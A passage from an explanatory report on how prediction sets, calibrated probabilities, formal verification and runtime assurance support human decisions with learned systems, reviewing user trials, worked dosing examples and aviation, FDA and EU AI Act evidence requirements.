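The sets varied in length and were also shorter than the lists on average, so the trial can't fully separate the two benefits. In a follow-up with 50 new people, accuracy on the emotion task fell to 57 per cent with less efficient sets, which averaged 2.8 answers instead of 2.5. Most of the improvement came from cases where the set held one answer, which is little more than the model's best guess with a sign of high confidence. No group saw the best guess with a probability beside it, so the trial doesn't show that a set is better than that.

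On the emotion and name tasks, the model alone was more accurate than the people who used its sets. The researchers hid how the model ranked the answers, so participants couldn't simply copy its first choice. They also told participants the right answer after every question, which few doctors or safety operators can expect.

### Blur, snow and frost

People are most useful when a model is given inputs it was not built for. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, tested this situation with 600 people, who each labelled 16 photographs from a list of 1,000 labels. The researchers had distorted 12 of the photographs with heavy blur, snow or frost. Participants saw no AI advice, the model's top answer with its confidence score, its top ten answers with their scores, or a 95 per cent conformal set sorted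 by the model's confidence.

On distorted images that were still easy for the model, accuracy was 80 per cent when people saw sets, 86 per cent when they saw ten answers and 90 per cent when they saw one. On distorted images that were hard for the model, the results depended on the size of the set.

| Display | Smaller sets (30 labels on average): right label shown | Accuracy | Larger sets (91 labels on average): right label shown | Accuracy |
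|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | none | 24% | none | 52% |
| Top answer | 0% | 17% | 10% | 41% |
| Top ten answers | 60% | 36% | 20% | 30% |
| Conformal set | 90% | 45% | 90% | 51% |

People were almost twice as accurate with the smaller sets as without advice. The larger sets did not help, but they avoided the harm that the other displays caused. A wrong top answer often misled people who would have done better alone.

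Each half of the table is based on only ten images, and the sets' 90 per cent coverage was partly luck. Zhang and colleagues had calibrated on clear photographs, so the guarantee did not apply to distorted ones, and they report coverage of around 80 per cent in other samples of distorted images. A distortion that made the model confidently wrong would have produced small sets without the right label. That would be dangerous, because on the distorted images nearly half of the people given sets never chose a label outside them.

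Participants judged the value of the displays poorly. They said they would pay $1.78 on average to use the sets again, but the sets had earned them only about $1 more than people without advice received. They would pay about the same for the other displays.

### Pharmacists and a histogram

The participants in both trials were members of the public. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) at the University of Michigan tested 30 pharmacists on a task that is part of a pharmacist's job. Each compared photographs of filled pill bottles with reference images and accepted or rejected the fill, 100 times with AI help and 100 times without.

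Fifteen pharmacists saw only marks showing whether the pill's imprint, colour, shape and score line matched. The other 15 also saw a histogram of 50 probabilities, which the software produced by running the same network 50 times with a different random part switched off each time. A narrow peak meant that the runs agreed. The histogram was not a guaranteed interval, because nobody had calibrated its spread against real errors, and all 50 runs can agree on the wrong pill.

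The AI was normally over 98 per cent accurate, but the researchers chose the images so that its advice was wrong in 18 of the 100 cases. The table gives the share of correct decisions. The figures for decisions made without help are averages over all wrong fills or all correct ones.

| Situation | Cases per pharmacist | No help | Match marks only | Marks and histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fill, AI says reject | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
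| Wrong fill, AI says accept | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Correct fill, AI says accept | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Correct fill, AI says reject | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| All cases | 100 | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

Lester and colleagues conclude from the second row that the histogram protected pharmacists against advice to accept a wrong fill. In that row, 15 pharmacists made two decisions each, and the percentages correspond to 25 correct decisions out of 30 with the histogram and 23 without it. Detecting a difference that small with 80 per cent probability would take about 560 independent decisions in each group. The fourth row, with 240 decisions per group, is stronger evidence that the histogram helped when the advice was wrong. In that row, however, both groups did worse than pharmacists with no AI.

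The histogram also made pharmacists doubt good advice. Suppose that 15 of every 1,000 prescriptions are wrongly filled, in line with an error rate that Lester and colleagues cite, and that the AI's advice is always right. At the measured rates, pharmacists with marks alone would miss 1.2 wrong fills and send back 8 correct ones, while those with the histogram would miss 0.6 and send back 58 correct ones. Each additional error caught would require about 80 extra checks. That may be worth it for a drug that can kill, but probably not for every prescription.

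The histogram group answered faster in all four situations. When the AI wrongly rejected a correct fill, for example, they took 7.6 seconds on average, compared with 9.3 for the other group. But they were also younger, with an average age of 36 compared with 43, which may explain part of the difference. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (Tsai, Kim and colleagues, 2025), an eye-tracking analysis apparently of the same 30 pharmacists, found that showing the uncertainty made people look longer at the original photographs. That is hard to reconcile with the faster answers, and both results are uncertain because each group had only 15 people.

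### Fewer people admit that they don't know

Sometimes a reviewer's best choice is to decline to decide and instead order another test or call a specialist. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on declining to answer, with 3,132 people. The researchers asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, because the language model they used nearly always got these questions wrong.

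In the first experiment, participants declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions without AI and 6 per cent when they could consult it. In a repeat with prepared AI answers, the rate fell from 44 to 3 per cent. The effect was just as strong when participants saw the advice without asking for it. When nothing was at stake, people with AI were right 9 per cent of the time and people without it 28 per cent. In the experiment that measured confidence, it averaged 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without.

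Financial incentives helped a little. When participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, they consulted the AI less and were right more often. In the experiment with a reminder of the stakes before every question, participants declined to answer 8 per cent of questions with AI available and 41 per cent without it.

The AI in these experiments gave a single fluent answer with no sign of doubt. A set of four answers might make people more willing to admit that they don't know, but Marcoccia and colleagues did not test sets or intervals. They also leave open whether the effect is as strong when the advice is usually right, as it would be for any policy a hospital had agreed to use.

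### Right answers in bad company

A set is useful to an expert only if its members are worth considering. Hagos, Suutala and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, using 438 image tiles from cervical smears taken at a hospital in rural Kenya. Four experts labelled every tile as normal, mildly abnormal, severely abnormal or an artefact. The researchers compared these labels with the sets from nine combinations of model and conformal method.

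The sets contained the majority label for 89 to 98 per cent of tiles when the coverage target was 95 per cent. But only 18 to 34 per cent of the sets matched the four experts' list of labels. On average, 18 to 37 per cent of the labels in a tile's set were ones no expert had chosen. Hagos and colleagues warn that a doctor who finds the right diagnosis in a set may take the others seriously too.

The guarantee only concerns whether the set contains the right label, so the mismatch does not contradict it. The four experts are also an imperfect standard, since their agreement was only fair and a fifth might have chosen some of the labels they rejected. Still, a doctor shouldn't read a conformal set as a list of plausible diagnoses. A small set also doesn't prove that the case is familiar. When the researchers tested the three models on images of bone marrow, which none of them had been trained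 on, the sets grew clearly larger for only one model.

### From naming things to choosing treatments

All of this evidence comes from classification. Participants named an object, an emotion or an entity, or judged whether two pills matched, and each question had a right answer that they could try to see for themselves. In the smear study, nobody used the sets to make a decision. None of these experiments showed people an interval for the outcome of a recommended dose, movement or route and measured whether they stopped the bad recommendations and allowed the good ones. Cresswell and colleagues list predictions of numerical outcomes, and the use of sets by experts such as doctors, as questions for later work.

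The results may not carry over to dosing decisions, because a pharmacist can check the pill again, while a doctor choosing a dose cannot yet see next month's blood pressure. The doctor would also need an interval for the alternative to compare with the one for the recommended dose. A hospital could test whether the results carry over by giving doctors case histories with the policy's dose alone, the dose with a predictive interval, or the dose with a probability that the patient will faint. The test could include some doses that experts know to be harmful.

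It would also have to score decisions by their consequences. Hullman and colleagues object to accuracy as a general measure of decision quality, because accuracy counts all mistakes equally and judges a decision by how it happened to turn out. A doctor who orders a test for melanoma may be right to do so even if the patient most likely has psoriasis, because missing a melanoma is so much worse.

### What a set leaves out

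They mainly criticise prediction sets for not ranking their members. If a set lists melanoma and psoriasis, the chance of melanoma could be 60 per cent or 6 per cent, and the doctor needs to know which. Someone who wants the best average result therefore has no single best way to act on a set. Some of Zhang's participants chose an answer first and then checked whether it was in the set, while others considered only answers from the set. Clinicians interviewed in earlier research said they would use sets to rule dangerous conditions in or out.

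People also misread the coverage as the chance that the set in front of them is right. Hullman and colleagues give an example with three possible states, in which a 95 per cent set leaves out a state that usually has a chance of one half. Someone who misreads the coverage will give that state a chance of 5 per cent. The real chance depends on how often that state is the answer when the model produces this set. If it was the answer in 10 of the last 40 such cases, the chance is about 25 per cent, and the sets could still have 95 per cent coverage overall.

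A calibrated probability doesn't have these problems. When a model is calibrated, about 10 per cent of the patients it gives a 10 per cent chance of fainting do faint. The doctor can multiply the probability by the harm of fainting and compare the results for two treatments.

#### One dose, chosen twice

Suppose the 58-year-old woman with high blood pressure can have a high or a low dose, and her doctor doesn't know how strongly she will respond to the drug. The doctor scores the possible results in points, where more is worse:

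| Dose | Strong response | Ordinary response | Weak response |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 200 (she faints) | 0 | 10 |
| Low | 0 | 10 | 20 |

A calibrated model gives an 8 per cent chance of a strong response, a 72 per cent chance of an ordinary one and a 20 per cent chance of a weak one. The average loss is 0.08 × 200 + 0.20 × 10, or 18 points, for the high dose and 0.72 × 10 + 0.20 × 20, or 11.2 points, for the low dose, so the doctor chooses the low dose.

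Now suppose the doctor sees only a set of possible responses. For simplicity, the set is built by adding the most likely responses until their chances reach the target. A cautious doctor finds the worst cost of each dose within the set and picks the dose with the lower one. A 90 per cent set contains the ordinary and weak responses, so the worst cost is 10 for the high dose and 20 for the low dose. The doctor picks the high dose, and the patient has an 8 per cent chance of fainting. A 95 per cent set contains all three responses, which raises the worst cost of the high dose to 200 and leaves the low dose at 20, so the doctor picks the low dose.

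Another patient has a 2 per cent chance of a strong response and a 78 per cent chance of an ordinary one. The average loss is 6 points for the high dose and 11.8 for the low dose, so the high dose is better. A 95 per cent set leads to the same choice, but a 99 per cent set includes the strong response and leads to the low dose.

The 95 per cent set works for both patients because it happens to fit the doctor's penalties for bad outcomes. With a 20 per cent chance of a weak response, the low dose becomes better on average once the chance of a strong one passes about 5 per cent. The set also begins to include a strong response at that point. If the penalty for fainting were 1,000 points instead of 200, the switch would come at 1 per cent, and the doctor would need a 99 per cent set. Whoever chooses the coverage level is therefore deciding how to weigh the penalties, perhaps without knowing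 what they are.

#### The case for the worst case

Hullman and colleagues do discuss an argument for the cautious rule, though, from earlier work by Shayan Kiyani and co-authors. Kiyani and co-authors considered a decision maker who sees only the set and knows nothing about the population except the set's coverage. This person wants a limit that the cost will stay below with, say, 95 per cent probability, and wants that limit to be as low as possible in the least favourable population that fits the coverage. They proved that, for any coverage of at least 50 per cent, the best strategy is the cautious rule, which is to choose the action whose worst cost within the set is lowest.

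The limit holds because, if a patient's real response is in the set, her cost can't exceed the highest cost in the set. With 95 per cent coverage, at most 5 per cent of patients can therefore have a cost above the highest in their set.

This protects the doctor against a bad model. If the model puts the chance of a strong response at 2 per cent when it is really 8, a doctor who weighs the harms by their probabilities will choose the high dose, which averages 18 points instead of 11.2. Conformal sets keep their overall coverage even when the model's probabilities are wrong. Calibrating the probabilities is harder, because the data needed can grow exponentially with the number of possible answers. But a doctor who mainly fears one outcome, such as fainting, needs only one probability, which is much easier to check against past cases.

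The worst-case rule also has a serious gap because it ignores every response outside the set. If strong responders are 4 per cent of patients, 95 per cent sets can leave out the strong response for all of them and still meet their coverage guarantee. Those patients could then all get the high dose and faint. The remedy is to calibrate a separate threshold for strong responders, as Vovk did for spam.

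A hospital that trusts its model's probabilities should show them to the doctor, ideally for the outcome that matters most. If it doesn't trust them, prediction sets with the worst-case rule are a reasonable choice, provided that the coverage guarantee holds separately for rare and severe outcomes.

### When the expert goes first

Neither display includes information that the doctor can see but the model lacks. A 2 per cent chance of fainting may be correct for patients with the same records as this woman, but not for those who also arrive pale and unsteady. Hullman and colleagues point out that a doctor with such information can make worse decisions by trusting a probability, even a calibrated one, over what they know.

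Some earlier designs made people choose from a set of options given by the model. In an experiment by Eleni Straitouri and Manuel Gomez Rodriguez (2023), this restriction made people more accurate, but it also prevents them from correcting the model when the set is wrong. One solution is to let the expert contribute to the set.

In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025), the expert first lists the answers they consider plausible, and the model then removes some and adds others. The model scores how unlikely each answer is and applies one threshold to answers on the expert's list and another to the rest. The user sets one limit on the chance that the model removes a right answer the expert had listed, and another on the chance that it fails to add a right answer the expert had missed.

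Suppose a hospital has 200 past cases, and the doctor's list contained the right diagnosis in 160 of them. The hospital wants to lose at most 5 per cent of the diagnoses that doctors get right and to recover at least 70 per cent of those they miss. It sets the threshold for listed answers at the 153rd smallest score among the right diagnoses in the 160 cases, and the threshold for unlisted answers at the 29th smallest among those in the other 40. If doctors keep listing the right diagnosis 80 per cent of the time, the final set contains it at least 90 per cent of the time (0.80 × 95 + 0.20 × 70). The model removes the right diagnosis for at most 4 per cent of patients and adds it for at least 14 per cent.

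The guarantee holds for any model and any expert, as long as new cases and the expert's way of making lists resemble those in the calibration data. But the expert's way of making lists may change. For example, a doctor who learns that the model usually catches rare diseases may stop listing them. Noorani and colleagues therefore give a second version that adjusts the thresholds after every case, much as adaptive conformal inference does for a vehicle. In their tests on images, medical questions and numerical predictions, suitably tuned joint sets were smaller than the human's or the model's own sets, had higher coverage, or both.

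*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to a conversation in which the person and the model take turns revising their sets. The user defines what counts as harm. For example, the model might have to keep a right answer if the person has ever listed it, or only if the person has listed it twice in a row. In tests on simulated medical conversations and on real people solving picture puzzles, the method kept both error rates near their targets, and tightening or loosening the targets changed people's accuracy in predictable ways.

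Both adaptive versions need the right answer after each case. A biopsy may supply the right diagnosis within days, but when the choice is between two doses, no one ever learns how the patient would have done on the other dose.

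## What aviation, medical device and EU rules ask for as evidence

The maker of an insulin pump, an industrial robot or an aircraft system must satisfy a regulator's rules before selling it. Regulators decide what counts as evidence, and they wrote most of their rules before learned policies were common. Aviation has one of the strictest targets, and aircraft collision avoidance shows how far a statistical guarantee can go towards meeting it.

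### One failure in a billion hours

Under American and European rules for large aircraft, a failure that would cause a crash must be "extremely improbable". Regulators interpret this as no more than about one per billion flight hours for each kind of catastrophic failure. They derived the number from accident records. Large aircraft once had about one serious accident per million hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. If an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, dividing that rate equally among them gives about one per billion hours for each.

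Testing alone cannot show that a system meets the target of one failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, supporting that rate at 95 per cent confidence would take 3 billion hours without a failure. A thousand test aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years. Ten years without a failure would support only a rate below 34 per billion hours, and a change to the software could require the testing to start again.

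Conformal prediction has the same difficulty. With a permitted error of one in a billion, the interval is infinite unless there are at least 999,999,999 calibration cases.

Engineers rely on the design as well as on tests. If two sensors fail independently, each once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. For software, regulators expect a strict development process rather than a failure rate. In this process, the developer traces the code back to written requirements and tests it against them.

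That process does not suit a neural network, because its behaviour comes from data. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) gives this as the reason the existing software standards are insufficient. The CAA, Britain's aviation regulator, has consulted on a special condition for machine learning because the specifications for small aeroplanes don't cover it adequately.

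Collision avoidance is a somewhat easier case, because the system matters only when another aircraft is close. Suppose a drone is on a collision course once in 10,000 flight hours. A system that fails in one out of 100,000 such encounters meets the target, and 300,000 encounters without a failure would be enough to show that it does. Developers can simulate that many encounters by generating them from radar recordings of real traffic. They count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The resulting bound accounts for the limited number of simulated encounters, but not for differences between the simulation and the airspace where the drone will fly.

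### Proving what a network will do

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for drones. It recommends one of five actions: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or no turn ("clear of conflict"). The recommendations come from a table that takes up about 2 gigabytes, too much for some aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table in a few megabytes. Each network takes the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds as input, and gives every action a score. The system recommends the action with the lowest score.

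In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford published Reluplex, a program that can prove statements about such networks. One statement is that "clear of conflict" must never have the lowest score when another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and approaching head-on, with both flying fast. The statement covers infinitely many combinations of inputs, so nobody could test them all.

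A much smaller network shows how the proof works. It has one input, x, between −1 and 1, and two hidden units, the first receiving x and the second −x. Like the units in the ACAS Xu networks, each outputs zero when its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on unchanged. The network adds the two outputs, and we want to prove that the sum never exceeds 1.

Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so bounding the units separately shows only that their sum is at most 2. Splitting the problem into two cases lowers this bound to 1. If x is positive or zero, the first unit outputs x and the second outputs 0, so the sum is x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs −x, so the sum is −x, which is also at most 1. The network is linear within each case, which makes its maximum easy to find.

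Each ACAS Xu network has 300 such units, which give up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. Reluplex splits a unit into cases only when it cannot settle the question otherwise. Katz and colleagues used it to check ten properties. Reluplex proved most of them, ran out of time on some networks, and found inputs for which other networks violated a property. Such counterexamples are useful because they show engineers exactly which situations to fix.

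Random testing could easily miss a rare input that breaks a rule. If one input in 10 million does so, a million random tests have a 90 per cent chance of finding nothing. Those tests would then support an upper bound of 3 in a million on the share of bad inputs, whereas a proof would rule out any bad inputs.

However, the proof covers only the network and the stated inputs, while a statistical bound from flight trials covers everything that took part in them, including the sensors and the pilot. If the other aircraft is 1,700 feet away but the sensor reports 2,500, the statement above doesn't apply, and the network may recommend no turn. A pilot may also react too late to a correct recommendation. The statement is also weak, since it rules out "clear of conflict" but would allow a turn in the wrong direction. Rounding errors can invalidate a proof too. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in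 2020 that such errors can make a network misclassify an image that a verifier had certified as safe.

An engineer can combine the two kinds of guarantee. Suppose a calibrated interval puts the distance reading within 200 feet of the true distance in 99 per cent of encounters, and the other readings are exact. To cover true distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, the engineer has to prove the statement for readings from 1,300 to 2,000 feet. The network can then wrongly report "clear of conflict" in this situation in at most 1 per cent of encounters. The sensor's error now limits the guarantee, and 1 per cent is a thousand times the rate allowed for the drone in the earlier example.

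### A simpler controller in reserve

In runtime assurance, a monitor tracks the aircraft and, if danger is near, switches control from the learned controller to a simpler backup. Engineers can certify the backup by conventional methods, so they do not have to prove that the learned controller is safe. F-16 fighters have a system of this kind for human pilots, which pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground.

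Suppose a learned controller flies a drone towards a boundary at 20 metres per second. The backup can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. The handover takes half a second, which adds 10 metres, and the measured position may be wrong by 5 metres. The monitor therefore has to switch to the backup at least 55 metres from the boundary. The 5-metre margin for position error could come from a predictive interval, but an interval with 90 per cent coverage would let the error exceed the margin in one case in ten.

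This arrangement makes a statistical bound on the learned controller much more useful. If the backup has to take over at most once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor and backup fail in at most one takeover in a million, the combined failure rate is at most one per billion hours. About 3,000 hours without a takeover support the first limit at 95 per cent confidence. The second limit has to come from the design and analysis of the monitor and backup, which is feasible only if they are simple.

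The calculation fails if the same cause can make both layers fail. Fog that causes the learned controller to make an error may also affect the monitor if they share a camera. The backup must also have a safe action whenever it takes over, and an aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air. For ACAS Xu, Mathieu Damour and colleagues proposed a hybrid in 2021 that uses the neural networks where a proof succeeds and otherwise falls back on the original table, which the networks were meant to imitate. The hybrid needs much less memory than the full table.

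### What EASA has proposed

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published proposals on machine learning but no final rules. In November 2025 it proposed general specifications, which it describes as a response to the high-risk requirements in the EU's AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not responded to them by September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation.

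EASA's concept papers describe in more detail what developers can expect. They classify systems by the human user's role. A system that advises a pilot to turn would be Level 1, one that turns the aircraft under a pilot's supervision Level 2, and one that operates with little or no human intervention Level 3. In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed a third issue of the paper, which adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind many learned policies.

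EASA asks for "quantifiable generalisation bounds" in the second issue of its paper (2024). These limit how much worse a model may perform on new data than on the data used to develop it. EASA also asks applicants to have the system indicate how reliable its output is, based on monitoring or a measure of uncertainty. One example in the paper, reported by AIN (2024), is a camera-based landing system that outputs "uncertainty and validity flags" with its results. *CoDANN II*, a joint report by EASA and the company Daedalean, covers a network that spots other aircraft in camera images. The safety assessment includes uncertainty estimates and the detection of unfamiliar inputs.

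A guaranteed predictive interval would therefore be acceptable as part of the evidence, but EASA does not require one or set a coverage level. A generalisation bound is closer to a risk bound, because it concerns average performance rather than the outcome of a single landing.

In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) also asks applicants for evidence that the system works "safely and reliably within its declared operational domain", meaning the conditions the developer designed it for. The evidence includes robustness tests, version control, and data that represent those conditions. The developer of a conformal interval has to define the same conditions, because the coverage guarantee applies only to cases like those used for calibration.

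EASA suggests that regulators ask how the operator will detect and manage "performance degradation, data drift", misuse and unexpected behaviour once the system is in service. It also warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". Regulators should check whether the human's oversight role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions. A pilot with seconds to judge a recommended turn may not have time to read an interval.

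The evidence required also depends on how much people rely on the system. EASA says a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently checks its output.

### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) covers learned software in two guidance documents. The broader one, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, came out in January 2025 as a draft marked "Not for Implementation". In February 2026 the final version was still on the FDA's B-list of topics it plans to finish if resources permit.

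The draft recommends that manufacturers test the software on data kept separate from development and report its performance with confidence intervals, both overall and for relevant groups of patients. Suppose that software to predict fainting correctly predicts 270 of 300 cases, or 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 86 to 93. Among patients over 75 it predicts 24 of 30, or 80 per cent, with an interval of 63 to 90. The second interval is too wide to show whether older patients get worse predictions. To narrow it to about 5 points either side, the manufacturer would need about 250 cases of fainting in that age group.

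These are confidence intervals for average performance. The FDA does not generally require a predictive interval for each patient, but manufacturers can include one if they show that it works. They would also have to describe the device's risks and the data behind it, and test whether users understand it. The draft also recommends a plan for monitoring performance after release. Most devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, where the manufacturer must show that the device is at least as safe and effective as one already on sale. As a result, devices usually have no fixed limit on failures like the one in aviation.

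The FDA's rule for glucose sensors that can feed automated insulin systems is an exception, and it closely resembles the guarantees in conformal prediction. This binding regulation requires the manufacturer to measure what share of readings below 70 mg/dL fall within 15 mg/dL of the true blood sugar. The lower 95 per cent confidence bound on that share must be above 85 per cent. If a trial had 200 independent readings, at most 21 could fall outside the range. The regulation fixes the width of the interval and requires the manufacturer to prove its coverage. Like Vovk's guarantee, it uses both a confidence level and a coverage level. It also sets separate requirements for low, normal and high readings, so good accuracy at normal levels cannot make up for dangerous errors at low ones. The rule covers the sensor's measurements, not the outcome of an insulin dose, but the FDA could write a similar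 rule for predicted outcomes.

#### Changes agreed in advance

The second document, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is final. A manufacturer can include a plan in its original application that describes future updates, how it will make and test them, and their risks. It can then release the updates the plan covers without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Other changes may still need a new application.

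The safety test from the insulin study would fit into such a plan, which would state the minimum performance, the number of tests and the fresh data for each one. With 12 monthly updates and a total permitted chance of error of 5 per cent, each test can have only a 0.42 per cent chance of error, which makes the margin from Hoeffding's inequality 35 per cent wider than for a single test at 5 per cent.

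### Articles 14 and 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems in many industries. *Article 15*, on the European Commission's website, requires these systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy" and providers to declare the level and the metrics in the instructions for use. It does not specify what level is appropriate or mention confidence or predictive intervals.

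Two providers could therefore both declare 95 per cent accuracy, one after 100 test cases and the other after 100,000. The first result is compatible with a true accuracy of 89 to 98 per cent, the second with 94.9 to 95.1. Providers may publish these intervals, but the article doesn't explicitly require it. The Commission has to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which could close this gap.

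Article 15 also requires resilience to errors and faults, and lists "backup or fail-safe plans" as one way to achieve it. Runtime assurance would be such a plan. For systems that keep learning in use, the provider must address feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. A related problem arises when pedestrians react to a car, because the car's actions then affect its later inputs.

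The human oversight rules on the European Commission's *Article 14* page require that people can "correctly interpret" the output, override it, stop the system in a safe state, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. These rules don't mention intervals either. A provider could offer an interval to help with interpretation, but people often misread coverage, so the interval would not by itself show that users interpret the output correctly.

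*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts checklists, which are cheap but may be weak evidence that oversight works, with experiments on users, which are expensive and depend on the setting. An experiment seems worth the money for a dosing system. Suppose doctors stop 45 of 50 dangerous doses hidden among ordinary recommendations. If their decisions are independent, the provider can say with 95 per cent confidence that doctors miss at most 20 per cent of doses like these. People can then judge whether that limit is low enough, whereas a checklist would show only that the system had a stop button.

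Besides accuracy and oversight, the provider has to document its risk management, data, record keeping, transparency and cybersecurity.

#### The postponed dates

These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both. How the requirements take effect depends on the product:

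| Product | How the high-risk requirements take effect | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Software for emergency patient triage | directly, as a listed use | 2 December 2027 |
| Dosing software in a medical device that needs outside assessment | directly, alongside the medical device rules | 2 August 2028 |
| Industrial robot with a learned safety component | through new requirements in the machinery rules | by 2 August 2028 |
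| Learned safety component in an aircraft | through aviation rules, which must take them "into account" | depends on those rules |

The medical device row may still change, because the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where existing product laws already give at least as much protection as the Act. Where they do, providers may not have to meet some of the Act's requirements separately.

Systems on the market before these dates are generally exempt until their makers significantly change the design. A hospital that buys a dosing system in 2027 therefore can't assume the system meets Articles 14 and 15. The hospital can require the missing evidence before buying, including the number of test cases, results for its own patient groups, and a trial of whether its doctors stop dangerous doses.
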